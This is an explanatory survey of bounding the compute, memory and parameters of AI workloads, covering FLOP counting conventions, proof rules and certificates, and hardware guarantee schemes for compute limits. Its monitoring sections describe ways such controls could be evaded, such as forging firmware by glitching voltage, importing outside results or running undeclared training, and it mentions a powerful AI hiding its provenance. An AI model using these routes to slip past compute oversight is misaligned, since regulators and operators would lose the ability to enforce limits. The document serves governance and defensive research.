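# Static bounds on the compute, memory and parameter count of AI workloads

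## Computation graphs, and what can be counted before they run

A static bound is a limit on the resources a program can use, derived from the program without running it. An AI workload is any job that trains a model or uses a trained one. Three quantities are natural to bound for such a job: the total number of arithmetic operations, the most memory it uses at any one time, and the number of parameters, which are the numbers in the model that training sets.

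AI programs seem well suited to this kind of analysis because they mostly multiply large arrays of numbers. The number of operations in an ordinary array multiplication depends on the sizes of the arrays, not the values in them. Anyone who knows the sizes can therefore calculate it by hand before the program runs, even if the job will use many chips.

Operators of shared clusters of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, are the people who most often want such a number. Their scheduling software has to decide which jobs can share a chip before the jobs start, and a job that needs more memory than the chip has will crash. *xMem* (Shi, Pezaros and Elkhatib, 2025) cites studies in which out-of-memory errors accounted for 9% of failed training jobs in production clusters at both Microsoft and Meta. Reserving far too much memory avoids the crash but leaves the surplus unused. Engineers must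 also plan how to split large models across many chips. *Colossal-Auto* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that searches for a good split automatically, and it needs operation and memory counts for every step of the model before the search can begin.

Governments can also use the number to regulate AI. The European Union's AI Act measures a model's training computation in floating-point operations, and an inspector enforcing a limit on computation would rather know before a job runs that it will stay under the limit.

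### Tensors, operators and the graph

A tensor is an array of numbers, and its shape lists its size along each dimension. For example, a table with 32 rows of 784 numbers has shape 32 × 784. Each tensor also has a data type, which determines how many bytes each number takes up (four in the common 32-bit format). An operator takes one or more tensors and produces a new one, for instance by multiplying two matrices or adding two tensors entry by entry.

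Operators chained together form a computation graph. *A Learned Performance Model for Tensor Processing Units* (Kaufman, Phothilimthana et al., 2021) defines it as a directed graph without cycles. Each node is a tensor operation, and each edge carries the output of one node to the input of another.

Take a small network that recognises handwritten digits in images of 28 × 28 pixels, 32 images at a time. Its input X has shape 32 × 784, with one row per image. The first layer multiplies X by a parameter matrix W₁, of shape 784 × 512, and adds a bias of 512 parameters. An operator called ReLU then replaces every negative number in the result with zero, giving H. The second layer multiplies H by W₂, of shape 512 × 10, and adds a bias of 10 parameters, giving ten scores per image, one for each digit.

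| Operator | Shape of result | Parameters | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| X × W₁ + bias | 32 × 512 | 401,920 | 25,690,112 |
| ReLU | 32 × 512 | 0 | 0 |
| H × W₂ + bias | 32 × 10 | 5,130 | 327,680 |
| Total | | 407,050 | 26,017,792 |

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with a fractional part. Chip speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of FLOPs performed per second. The last column of the table follows from a single formula. Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix gives a result with mn entries. Each entry is the sum of k products, so computing it takes k multiplications and k − 1 additions. The exact total is therefore mn(2k − 1) FLOPs.

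Nearly everyone rounds this up to 2mkn. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* reaches that figure by counting multiply-accumulates, steps in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum. Each entry takes k of them, and each counts as two operations. The operation counter in PyTorch, a widely used framework for writing AI models, uses the same formula, with a programmer's comment that 2k − 1 would technically be right. For a layer with a bias, 2mkn is exact, because adding the bias supplies the one missing addition per entry. The first layer therefore takes exactly 2 × 32 × 784 × 512 FLOPs. Counting ReLU's 16,384 comparisons with zero would add 0.06% to the total.

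The choice of convention can change a count much more than that. AIcrowd's *FLOP Counting Model*, which documents a counter named Flopscope, treats a multiply-accumulate as one operation, so a matrix product counts as mkn operations. Meta's library fvcore does the same, and Detectron2's *Source code for fvcore.nn.flop_count* notes that "Flop is not a well-defined concept". Under this rule the digit network takes 13,008,896 FLOPs, half the figure in the table, although the computation is identical. Anyone who compares a count with a ceiling has to check that both follow the same rule. The figures below use the more common rule of two FLOPs per multiply-accumulate.

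Operations are harder to count for operators other than matrix multiplication. An exponential appears in the graph as one operation per entry, but according to AIcrowd, a processor computes it with a polynomial approximation that takes about 14 floating-point instructions. This would hardly change the total for the digit network, because matrix products make up almost all the work.

### From Python to the chip

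Programmers write networks like this one in Python, and a chain of software turns the Python into instructions for a chip. *Ahead-of-time lowering and compilation*, a walkthrough for Google's JAX framework, follows the function 2x + y through these steps. JAX first traces the function by running the Python code with only the shape and data type of x and y, and records the operations in a graph, here one multiplication and one addition. It then translates, or "lowers", the graph into the input language of the XLA compiler. XLA produces an executable for the target chip, and the program can then run on actual values.

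PyTorch works similarly. According to its *torch.compiler* documentation, one component captures the graph, another adds the backward pass (the operators that calculate how each parameter should change during training), and a third generates code for the chip. Under PyTorch's *torch.export IR Specification* (2023), every tensor in an exported graph carries its shape and data type. A size unknown until the run appears as a symbol, and the exported program can hold lower and upper limits for it.

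Compilers rewrite the graph before it runs. *Deep Learning Compilers* (Wen, Wang and Jiao, 2026) lists the usual rewrites. The compiler computes constant expressions in advance, merges duplicate calculations, and deletes calculations whose results are never used. It also fuses neighbouring operators into one, so that their intermediate results don't have to be written to the chip's main memory and read back. Some of these rewrites change the number of operations. If the programmer of 2x + y declares that x will always be 7, JAX passes the constant 14 to the compiler, and only the addition remains of the original two operations.

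After fusion, the compiler turns each group of nodes into a kernel, a low-level program that the chip runs as a unit. In the 104 programs that Kaufman and colleagues collected, kernels contained 41 nodes on average, and some contained 1,000.

Wen and colleagues divide this route into model, graph, kernel and hardware levels, and a count means something different at each. At the model level, which is the Python source, one can count the parameters from the declared layer sizes but usually not the operations, because the source doesn't specify the input size. The function 2x + y takes two operations if x and y are single numbers and two million if they are arrays of a million numbers.

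All the shapes first become available at the graph level, which is where Liu and colleagues take their counts. Their tracer infers the shape and data type of every output without computing any of them, and records the FLOPs and bytes of each node as it goes. A count on this graph is exact for the graph itself, but it leaves out whatever the compiler does next. According to a comment in JAX's source code, compiler optimisations "may drastically affect the cost".

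One can also count operations after compilation. For 2x + y, JAX then reports 2.0 FLOPs, even though the example uses integers and so contains no floating-point arithmetic. JAX's developers describe these figures as estimates for debugging, which may differ between versions or even between calls. Kaufman and colleagues note that XLA's own counts for a kernel have a related weakness, because the analysis behind them does not precisely model how the compiler will generate the final code.

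That code can make the chip do much more arithmetic than the graph contains. A GPU computes a matrix product in rectangular tiles, and it does the arithmetic for a whole tile even when part of the tile lies outside the matrix. NVIDIA gives an example in which a change to the matrix adds only 0.39% to the required work but makes the chip execute 1.5 times as many operations. The overhead would be greater for the second layer of the digit network, whose result has 320 entries, because the smallest tile on NVIDIA's list, 64 × 64, does the arithmetic for 4,096. A proof about the graph therefore needs a further argument to establish what the chip will execute.

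### Exact counts, bounds and estimates

The total operation count is the sum of the FLOPs of every operator that runs, and the parameter count is the total number of entries in the tensors that training adjusts. Peak memory is the largest number of bytes the program holds at any one moment, so it depends on when the program creates and frees each tensor.

The digit network shows this on a small scale. Its parameters take up 1.63 MB at four bytes each. While ReLU runs, memory has to hold the parameters, the images, and ReLU's input and output, which total 1.86 MB. A version of ReLU that overwrites its input lowers the peak to 1.80 MB without changing the FLOPs or the final scores. Shi and colleagues show a much larger effect in a sequence of identical tensors, where the peak falls from 196 MB to 118 MB when the program releases one block of memory at a different point. Part of the reason is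 that PyTorch requests GPU memory in large segments, often larger than it currently needs, and keeps them for reuse.

A batch of exactly 32 images requires exactly 26,017,792 FLOPs, or 813,056 per image. If the batch can hold anywhere from 1 to 32 images, 26,017,792 is instead an upper bound. The bound is sound, meaning that no permitted run can exceed it. The count for one image, 813,056, is a lower bound, since no permitted run can do less. A scheduler can use a lower bound on memory to reject a job immediately if the bound exceeds the chip's memory.

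A trillion FLOPs is also a sound upper bound for this network, but it is too high to be useful. A bound is tight when it is close to what the run really uses, so the same bound can be tight for one run and loose for another. For example, 26,017,792 FLOPs is exact for a full batch and 32 times too high for a single image. PyTorch's counter can likewise overcount when the lengths of the text sequences in a batch are unavailable, because it treats every sequence as having the maximum length. Its totals are still not sound upper bounds in general, because an operator for which the counter has no formula can count as zero, as PyTorch's *FlopCounterMode* explains.

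An estimate should be close to the true value but may be too high or too low. Counts for object-detection models are often estimates, because these models do more work when they find more objects in a picture. The developers of Detectron2, Meta's object-detection library, therefore recommend averaging the count over several inputs.

Memory shows most clearly how far an estimate can miss. In *GPU Memory and Utilization Estimation for Training-Aware Resource Management*, Yousefzadeh-Asl-Miandoab, Karimzadeh and colleagues (2026) tested FakeTensor, a PyTorch tool that passes shapes through a model without allocating memory, on 2,030 model configurations. Its predictions were consistently too low, with a median error of 1.16 GB on chips with 40 GB of memory. The paper suggests a fixed safety margin of, for example, 4 GB. That would have covered about 95% of the configurations, but the estimate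 was off by more than 6.8 GB for one in a hundred. That error rate may be acceptable for a cluster that can restart a crashed job, but not for an inspector who has to certify that no job crosses a limit.

There are three broad approaches to getting a number that people can rely on. The first is to derive from the program, before it runs, a sound upper bound that covers every permitted run. The second is to count operations and memory as the chip uses them, and stop the job if it exceeds the limit. The third is to estimate within a margin, on the reasoning that a figure which is usually close, with some room to spare, is enough for most decisions. Tools sometimes combine these approaches. AIcrowd's Flopscope uses the shapes to calculate how much compute each operation needs, as in the first approach, but only when the program calls for that operation, and it refuses to execute any operation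 that would exceed the remaining budget.

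## The case for proving a limit before a workload runs

A proved limit covers every permitted run, whatever data the program receives. *An Approach to Static Performance Guarantees for Programs with Run-time Checks* (2018) contrasts this with profiling, which covers only the runs that were measured.

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that data-centre GPUs run an AI program only if it is certified safe. Each program would come with a formal proof that it meets a specification, and secure hardware would check the proof before letting the program start. Governments would require every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to build in this check. Tegmark and Omohundro compare the scheme to drug approval, except that the hardware would enforce it automatically. In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro later argued that liability law would not be an adequate substitute,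 because a powerful AI could hide where it came from.

The proposal relies on proofs being easy to check, even though they are hard to find. The proof checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, is only 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Anyone, even a hostile AI, could safely supply the proof, because a false statement has no valid proof.

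Tegmark and Omohundro want to prove much more than limits on computation. They would like proofs that an AI never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons, but nobody knows how to write those requirements as formal specifications. They also expect that the provable programs people deploy will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify.

A limit on operations or memory avoids both problems. Its specification is a single inequality, and checking it doesn't require understanding what the network has learned, because the count depends only on the sizes of the arrays. Of all the properties of a large neural network, this is probably the closest to being ready for this kind of hardware check.

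Checking in advance also catches an oversized job before the operator spends money on it. When a monitor stops a job at the limit, the operator has already paid for nearly all of it. If the limit exists because the finished model might be dangerous, a nearly finished version is already saved on disk.

### Declaring the computation in advance

Petrie and Aarne (2025) work out how hardware could enforce such a rule in *Part II* of their report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Their design adds a guarantee processor to an AI chip to monitor it and check that its work follows agreed rules, and a secure enclosure to protect against physical tampering.

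In an approach called static declaration, the developer first gives the guarantee processor a complete description of the job, including every mathematical operation and data transfer. The guarantee processor checks this description against the rules before the job begins. It then verifies that the chip runs the declared job, because the proof doesn't cover any other. If the guarantee processor can reliably see which kernels the chip receives, and has reason to trust that the chip follows them, it can read the operations from the kernels. Otherwise, it can recompute a random part of each result and compare it with the chip's output.

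A complete description could become very long. Petrie and Aarne estimate that one chip might run 10 kernels per second, each taking about 1 KB to describe. For 100,000 chips, the description would grow by 1 GB per second, or nearly 8 petabytes over 90 days. But training mostly repeats the same step, so a developer could declare one step and the number of repetitions. The checker would then need a rule for loops.

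Static declaration suits jobs that run the same operations whatever the data, such as a fixed number of inference steps with a network that uses all its parameters at every step. For other jobs, Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers declare each operation as it happens, which is closer to measurement.

One approach is a programming framework that makes some non-compliant programs impossible to write. For example, it could leave out loops whose length depends on data. It could also allocate the chips itself and require developers to state the model's architecture in advance, which would make the model's size trivial to verify. Such a framework would raise no false alarms about the operations it leaves out, but developers would have to change how they work. Adapting PyTorch would be quicker than building a new framework, but it could introduce security holes because PyTorch's developers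 did not write it to withstand attack.

The most secure version needs new chips. Petrie and Aarne's figures imply that chips with built-in guarantees would displace others in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer starts work on the new chips. Engineers could retrofit existing chips sooner, but the added parts might be easier for an attacker to disconnect.

### How a proof builds up a bound

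The checker must take a declared program and compute a number that no run can exceed. It can do this with four rules, one for each way of building a program out of smaller parts. The examples in the table use the digit network.

| Part of the program | Upper bound on its cost | Example | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator | Its entry in a cost table | First layer | 25,690,112 |
| A, then B | Bound of A + bound of B | Both layers | 26,017,792 |
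| If a test succeeds, A; otherwise B | Cost of the test + the larger of the two bounds | Second layer scores either 10 digits or 26 letters | 26,542,080 |
| Loop with at most K passes | K × (test + body) + one last test | 100 batches of digits | 2,601,779,200 |

In the third example, the program runs the first layer and then one of two versions of the second. The version for letters takes 851,968 FLOPs and the version for digits takes 327,680, so the rule counts the version for letters. The tests in these examples compare whole numbers, so they add no FLOPs.

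These rules are much older than modern AI. *CrossCheck I* (Dall'Olio, 2026) traces them to 1989 work by Alan Shaw and by Peter Puschner and Christian Koza on how long real-time programs could take to run. CrossCheck is a system for bounding the resources that C and C++ programs use. Dall'Olio proves the rules correct for a small programming language.

The loop rule requires showing that the loop makes at most K passes. Dall'Olio does this with a ranking potential, a quantity that is at most K when the loop starts, falls by at least 1 in each pass, and is at least 1 whenever a pass begins. For example, if a counter i starts at 0 and increases by 1 in each pass, and the loop continues while i is below 100, then 100 − i is a ranking potential and K is 100.

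Every bound has a starting condition, for example that the batch holds at most 32 images. The soundness theorem guarantees that if a program starts in a state that meets this condition, no execution exceeds any bound derived with the rules under that condition. This includes unfinished executions, so the theorem also covers programs that run forever. If a derivation relies on a bound for code that nobody has analysed, such as a library function, the guarantee holds only if that bound is true.

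The proof shows, for each rule, that if the bounds on the parts are correct, the bound on the whole is too. For a sequence, the bounds on the steps are added together. A conditional runs only one of its branches, so it can't use more than the larger of their two bounds.

Let w be the amount of a resource that a loop's test uses, and W the bound on what its body uses. We show by induction on m that if the potential is below m + 1, the rest of the loop uses at most m(w + W) + w. If the test fails, the loop ends after using w. If it succeeds, this pass uses at most w + W and leaves the potential below m. By the induction hypothesis, the rest of the loop then uses at most (m − 1)(w + W) + w, so the total is at most m(w + W) + w.

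The rules can produce loose bounds because they use the worst case at every step. CrossCheck's bound for a merge sort of 256 numbers is 3,148,271 units, partly because it counts each of the 511 function calls as merging the full list, although most calls handle only a few numbers. The bound is sound but wouldn't help much with planning.

### When a certificate is worth having

A certificate is data supplied with a program that lets a small checker confirm a claimed bound. For a fixed graph without loops, there is little reason to send one, because the checker can look up each operator's resource use and compute the sum itself. A graph of a million operators takes a million lookups and additions, and a certificate would only list the same additions. Somebody still has to prove that the program doing the sum is correct, but one proof covers every fixed graph.

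Certificates are useful when a proof takes some searching to find. Suppose the digit network accepts any batch size b up to 32. It performs 813,056b arithmetic operations, and the developer claims that this never exceeds 26,017,792. The certificate can be the single number 813,056. The checker multiplies b − 32 ≤ 0 by it and gets 813,056b − 26,017,792 ≤ 0, which is the claim. Such numbers are called Farkas multipliers, after Farkas's lemma on linear inequalities. With many inequalities, finding the right multipliers takes a solver, but checking them still takes only multiplication and addition.

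A CrossCheck certificate works the same way. It contains a simplified version of the program and, for each loop, its potential, facts that stay true from pass to pass, and the multipliers that prove the necessary inequalities. The checker does no searching and uses only integer arithmetic. Dall'Olio proves that if the checker accepts a certificate, every execution of the simplified program in it stays within the stated bound.

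CrossCheck's bounds can contain a product of two unknown sizes but not of three. A matrix product with dimensions m, k and n takes 2mkn arithmetic operations and is normally written in C as three nested loops. If all three dimensions are unknown, CrossCheck cannot express the bound for this operation, the most common one in a neural network. It could express the bound for the digit network, where only the batch size varies. A checker designed for tensor graphs could treat matrix multiplication as one operator that takes 2mkn arithmetic operations, but its rules would have to handle products of three sizes.

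### From proof-carrying code to CrossCheck

The idea of sending a proof along with a program comes from the computer scientist George Necula, who published it in 1997 under the name proof-carrying code. Its early applications included type safety, which rules out errors such as using a number as a memory address. Proof rules for running time already existed, for example in Hanne Riis Nielson's 1984 thesis.

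Karl Crary and Stephanie Weirich's *Resource Bound Certification* (2000) describes a system in which a function's type includes a limit on its running time, and the limit can depend on the function's arguments. Their compiler turns source programs into executables that carry the type information, so the recipient can check the limit with a type checker.

Crary and Weirich's method can check a limit, but someone has to supply it. In 2003 Martin Hofmann and Steffen Jost introduced automatic amortized resource analysis, which finds limits by itself. It treats resources as credits attached to a program's data. *Automatic Linear Resource Bound Analysis for Rust via Prophecy Potentials* (Lian and Wang, 2025) explains the method with a function that goes through a list, using 2 units at each element and 1 at the end.

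The analysis assigns α credits to each list element and δ credits to the function itself. The function uses 1 credit at the end of the list, so δ ≥ 1. At each element it has δ + α credits, uses 2 and must keep δ for the rest of the list, so δ + α ≥ 2 + δ. The smallest solution is α = 2 and δ = 1, which gives a bound of 2n + 1 for a list of n elements. A standard solver finds the two numbers, and anyone can check them by substituting them into the inequalities.

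Hofmann and Jost used the method to bound the memory of simple functional programs, and later researchers extended it to other resources and languages. Lian and Wang prove it sound for a core version of Rust, a language for systems software, but their tool finds only bounds that grow linearly with the input. *Handling Exceptions and Effects with Automatic Resource Analysis* (Chu, Guo and Hoffmann, 2026) covers programs that jump out of a function when an error occurs. It proves its analysis sound for a small functional language, and its tool for Standard ML also finds polynomial bounds. Earlier methods could not analyse 14 of its 20 test programs.

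Other researchers have worked closer to the hardware. *Execution Time Program Verification With Tight Bounds* (2022) describes a logic by Quentin Carbonneaux and colleagues that derives bounds while a compiler translates C into assembly code. In *Modeling and Analyzing Evaluation Cost of CUDA Kernels*, Muller and Hoffmann (2024) analyze programs written for NVIDIA's GPUs. Their tool, RaCUDA, finds bounds automatically, and they checked their soundness proofs with the proof assistant Coq.

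*CrossCheck I* appeared in November 2026. Its soundness proofs are written in Lean, where a small program called the kernel checks every step. The development has about 11,000 lines and 499 theorems. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote the certificate checker, the proof that it is sound, and the tool that produces the certificates. Tegmark and Omohundro would let an AI write programs and proofs but not the proof checker. Dall'Olio let Claude write the certificate checker too, and relied on Lean's kernel, which Claude did not write, to check the soundness proof.

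None of these systems takes a graph of tensor operators. RaCUDA comes closest, because operators run on a GPU as kernels, but it analyses kernels one at a time rather than a whole training job. Extending this work to tensor graphs looks like a fairly small step, because a tensor graph has fewer kinds of operation than C and the rules for sequences, branches and loops would carry over. The extension would need a formula for each operator's resource use and a proof that the formula matches a definition of what the operator does.

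### What the proof takes on trust

A proved bound holds on a real machine only if every assumption in the proof is true there. These assumptions make up the trusted base, which for an AI workload would contain at least the following:

- The cost table. Whether a multiply-accumulate counts as one operation or two is a convention, and the proof is valid either way.
- The checker as it actually runs. The Lean proof covers the definition of CrossCheck's checker, but Lean's compiler turns that definition into a working program, and an unverified piece of code reads in the certificate.
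- The translation from the developer's program to the one in the certificate. For AI this would be the software that captures a graph from Python.
- Facts that people supply, such as the range of an input or the cost of a library function.
- Everything between the graph and the chip, including the compiler, the kernels and the chip itself.
- The hardware that enforces the result. Petrie and Aarne describe attackers who replace a device's firmware, its built-in software, and briefly disturb the voltage at the moment the device checks the firmware's signature. The device may then accept the forgery. The people who can update the rules also need watching, and Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring signatures from several parties.

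*CrossCheck II* (Dall'Olio, 2026) offers some evidence on how often such assumptions fail. A second, simpler tool translates the source code independently, and the checker compares the two versions, which reduces the need to trust the translation. On a collection of small test programs, the versions matched for 152 of 161 certificates. Nearly all the others went unchecked because the second tool could not translate the code. In satellite software, the comparison exposed a real disagreement, where one tool treated a value read from memory as known and the other as unknown.

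People also made mistakes. Dall'Olio compared 84 loop limits from annotations in the test programs with the loop counts in actual runs, and found that two limits were too low by one. Any bound that used those two limits depended on a false assumption, even though every step of the calculation was correct.

### How easy these proofs are

A resource bound is easier to state than most properties one might want to prove about a program. A proof that the digit network reads digits correctly would need a mathematical definition of a handwritten 7, but a proof about its resource use can ignore the values of the images, parameters and scores. It can also be crude, because an overestimate is still a sound bound, whereas a proof of correctness has to get the answer exactly right.

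Dall'Olio's tests show that ordinary programs are harder to bound. The most relevant test uses a signal-processing library from the chip designer Arm. The library's functions, like neural networks, mostly do arithmetic on arrays. Without added assumptions, CrossCheck could bound only 161 of the 786 functions, because the array sizes were unknown inputs. When Dall'Olio assumed that every such input lay between 1 and 1,024, it could bound 616.

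The smaller test programs show a similar pattern. CrossCheck found no general bound for 87 of their 220 loops. In 55 of the 87, a variable in the loop's test had no known range. Another 27 had tests that the tool could not analyze, for example because the stopping point depended on the data. In the remaining 5, the ranges were known but the tool found no suitable potential. Knowing the sizes also tightens the bound. For a program that solves systems of linear equations, the bound fell from 22,961,019 units to 4,903 once the analysis used the program's actual sizes.

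Tensor graphs avoid the most common of these obstacles because they record the shape of every tensor and can record limits on any unknown sizes. I agree that resource bounds seem to be among the easiest properties to prove for such graphs.

The claim is weaker for programs in general. CrossCheck certified bounds for 147 of 553 C programs from a competition for tools that analyse termination and running time, while two established analysers, KoAT2 and CoFloCo, bounded 288 and 264. Hardware that accepted only CrossCheck certificates would have rejected at least 141 programs for which KoAT2 had found a bound. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that on a finite machine, somebody can violate any safety property that has no proof. In principle this applies to compute limits too, but a proof may exist and be too long for anyone to find, and the hardware would then reject a harmless program.

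AI may reduce this problem by finding more of the proofs. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reported that AI could write programs together with proofs of their correctness in 82% of test cases in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Those figures are a year old and concern correctness, which is usually harder to prove than a limit on resource use.

Even a perfect proof of a compute limit would establish very little about safety. The digit network requires the same amount of compute whether its parameters are trained, random or all zero. The bound is easy to prove because it doesn't depend on those values, but for the same reason it can't be used to distinguish a harmless model from a dangerous one of the same shape. Petrie and Aarne describe the number of operations used to create a model as a proxy for its capabilities. A compute limit could therefore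 prevent an AI from inventing bioweapons only if every model below the limit were too weak to do so. Researchers would have to establish that by studying models, because it can't be proved from a graph.

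## The cases for measuring during the run and for estimating

Even static declaration needs a guarantee processor to monitor the chip during the run, and the case for measurement is that this monitoring could be enough by itself. A device that already has to record what the chip executes can also add up the operations in the record. The total is the number of operations in the actual run, whereas a proof gives the maximum for any run the program allows.

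A proved bound can be close to the recorded total. For the program that scores either digits or letters, the bound is only 2% above the total that would be recorded if it scored digits. But if a loop can run up to 1,000 times and stops after 10, the bound is about 100 times the recorded total.

No analyser can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop, so a checker that works in advance has to reject some harmless programs. Petrie and Aarne think it is unclear how much this matters for AI workloads. A record of the run also avoids this problem, because it only has to list what the program did after each branch, without predicting which branch it would take.

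### Declaring each operation as it happens

The simplest kind of record is an audit trail, which Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. At random moments, the hardware stores a hash, or short fingerprint, of the chip's memory. An auditor later asks the developer for the full memory contents that match each hash, along with the code and data that explain how each memory state led to the next. The developer has to reveal a lot of confidential work, and the audit takes skilled engineers' time.

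Dynamic declaration would automate this. Whenever the developer's software sends a kernel to the chip, it declares which operation the kernel performs and on which blocks of memory. The guarantee processor checks the declaration and adds it to a computation graph. Periodically, for example whenever the job saves a copy of the parameters, the processor checks that the graph so far follows the rules. The language for these declarations could be small, because AI chips are specialised. Google's TPUs, for example, mainly support tensor operations, ordinary arithmetic and a few functions such as exponentials.

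As with static declaration, the guarantee processor can check the work by recomputing a random part of each result. Suppose the software declares the first layer of the digit network, whose result has 16,384 entries. Recomputing 80 of them, at 1,568 FLOPs each, takes about 0.5% of the layer's work. If 5% of the entries are wrong, the chance that all 80 checks miss them is 0.95⁸⁰, or 1.7%. The chance of missing them in two such batches is 0.03%. These odds hold only if the developer can't predict which entries the processor will pick.

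A processor for this purpose could be fairly weak. Petrie and Aarne would ideally like one that can keep up with a single streaming multiprocessor, which is one of the 192 units that do the arithmetic on an NVIDIA Blackwell chip, or about 0.5% of the chip. They expect the timing of the checks to be harder to get right. Badly timed checks could leave gaps for an attacker to exploit, but strict timing could slow down programs that run many operations at once.

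A correct result shows that the chip performed the declared operation, but not that it did nothing else. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a way to detect undeclared work from outside the chip. Kimpson clamped a sensor to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 GPU, recorded 23.4 hours of current, and fitted a statistical model only to recordings of permitted work (idling and running a small language model). The model flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training. When run continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of such training, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

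### Adding up the work of many chips

A current sensor can't count operations, so a limit on total compute needs a separate tally. Keeping that tally is hard when thousands of chips train a model together and constantly exchange results. Petrie and Aarne propose a distributed log of how many FLOPs could have contributed to each piece of data.

Their design relies on an interlock, a component that all data entering or leaving the chip must pass through. The interlock counts the FLOPs of its own chip, using hardware counters, the kernels the chip receives or its power consumption, and any error in that local count carries over into the log. The procedure has four steps:

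1. The operator turns each chip off and on again, which deletes any data left over from earlier work.
2. The interlock creates a new session identifier for itself and sets its FLOP count to zero.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock attaches its entire log. The log lists every source it knows of, with the latest count for each.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new sources to its own log. For a source it already knows, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

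Petrie and Aarne use a small example to show why it doesn't work for each chip to keep just one running total and add the sender's total whenever data arrives. Chip A performs 2,000 FLOPs and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back.

| Event | Running total on A | Running total on B | Log on A | Log on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 FLOPs | 2,000 | 0 | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
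| A sends its result to B | 2,000 | 2,000 | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 0 |
| B performs 1,000 FLOPs | 2,000 | 3,000 | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | 5,000 | 3,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |

The running total on A ends at 5,000 because it includes A's own 2,000 FLOPs twice. The entries in the log add up to the correct 3,000. Keeping the higher count works because a chip's count never falls, so the higher of two reports is the later one and already includes the lower. For the same reason, late or duplicate messages don't corrupt the total. Distributed databases use the same structure, called a grow-only counter.

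The log can still overcount, because it includes everything a chip has done since its last restart, even work unrelated to the data it sent. For a limit on compute, overcounting is safer than undercounting.

During a long message, the chip may keep computing after the interlock has sent the log but before it has sent all the data. The interlock can therefore attach a count somewhat higher than the current one and halt the message if the chip's count exceeds that number. This adds a fixed error that doesn't build up, because the receiver keeps the highest count instead of adding the reports together.

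The log is also small. Each entry needs 16 bytes for the session identifier and 12 bytes for the count, so a log of a million sources takes up roughly 30 MB, which is little compared with the gigabytes that accelerators typically send each other. For 100,000 chips the log would be about 3 MB, however long the job ran. The full description of those chips' operations would grow by 1 GB per second. For a million chips it would grow by 10 GB per second, which is faster than a solid-state drive can write.

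Work done outside the cluster is a harder problem, because a developer could bring in its results as if they were ordinary data. The interlock also records the amount of outside data it receives and a 32-byte hash of it. An auditor can later match the data to the hash and confirm that people produced it or that it is older than a required delay. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ FLOPs and the delay is three months. A developer who wanted to reach 10²⁷ by continuing from saved results would need ten runs, and the waiting alone would take more than two years. Petrie and Aarne note that the interlock might also miss work toward messages that no chip ever sends, such as failed attempts to generate training examples.

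Developers wouldn't have to publish these logs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) explains that guarantee processors could combine their records into a single verified statement, for example that training a model took less than a certain number of FLOPs. The statement would not reveal the exact number of FLOPs or the training method.

None of this is ready to use. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne set out a research programme costing $10 million to $100 million, and said the most significant breakthrough it could achieve was dynamic logging with automatic checks. They favour this approach because it would reveal less than a manual audit and restrict developers less than a special programming framework.

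Measurement still requires a proof that the log never undercounts. The proof is short, because a local operation raises one entry, a message copies entries, and a merge never lowers one. It covers every possible order of messages, which testing could not do. A measured total also comes too late to help decide whether to start a job, and Petrie and Aarne themselves consider static declaration suitable for jobs with a fixed sequence of operations.

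### Two ways to estimate training compute

The European Union already regulates models by estimates of their training compute. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. The provider of such a model has extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. The Commission also uses 10²³ FLOPs as a rough test of whether a model counts as general-purpose.

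The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to estimate the number. They are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

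In the annex to the guidelines, the European Commission (2025) describes two methods. One starts from the hardware:

C = N · L · H · U

C is the training compute and N is the number of chips. L is how long they run, in seconds, and H is their peak speed in FLOP/s. U is utilisation, the average share of that peak speed they achieve. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

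The other method starts from the architecture. It multiplies the number of training passes by the number of operations in each pass. For large language models that use all their parameters for every token (a word or part of a word), this comes to approximately

C ≈ 6 · P · D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 consists of roughly two FLOPs per parameter for each token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass.

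The annex applies the methods to eight unnamed models. For example, it applies the architecture method to Model A and the hardware method to Model H.

| | Model A | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| Published facts | 3.8 billion parameters, 3.3 trillion tokens | 370,000 GPU hours on NVIDIA H100s |
| Assumptions | The 6PD formula applies | Peak of 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s, utilisation of 50% |
| Calculation | 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² | 370,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.5 |
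| Training compute | 7.52 × 10²² | 6.59 × 10²³ |
| Range at ±30% | 5.3 to 9.8 × 10²² | 4.6 to 8.6 × 10²³ |

(The annex gives 6.5 × 10²³ for Model H, apparently because it truncates instead of rounding.) Model H has only 1 billion parameters, but its training took almost nine times as much compute as Model A's. A limit on parameters would therefore rank the two models in the opposite order from a limit on training compute.

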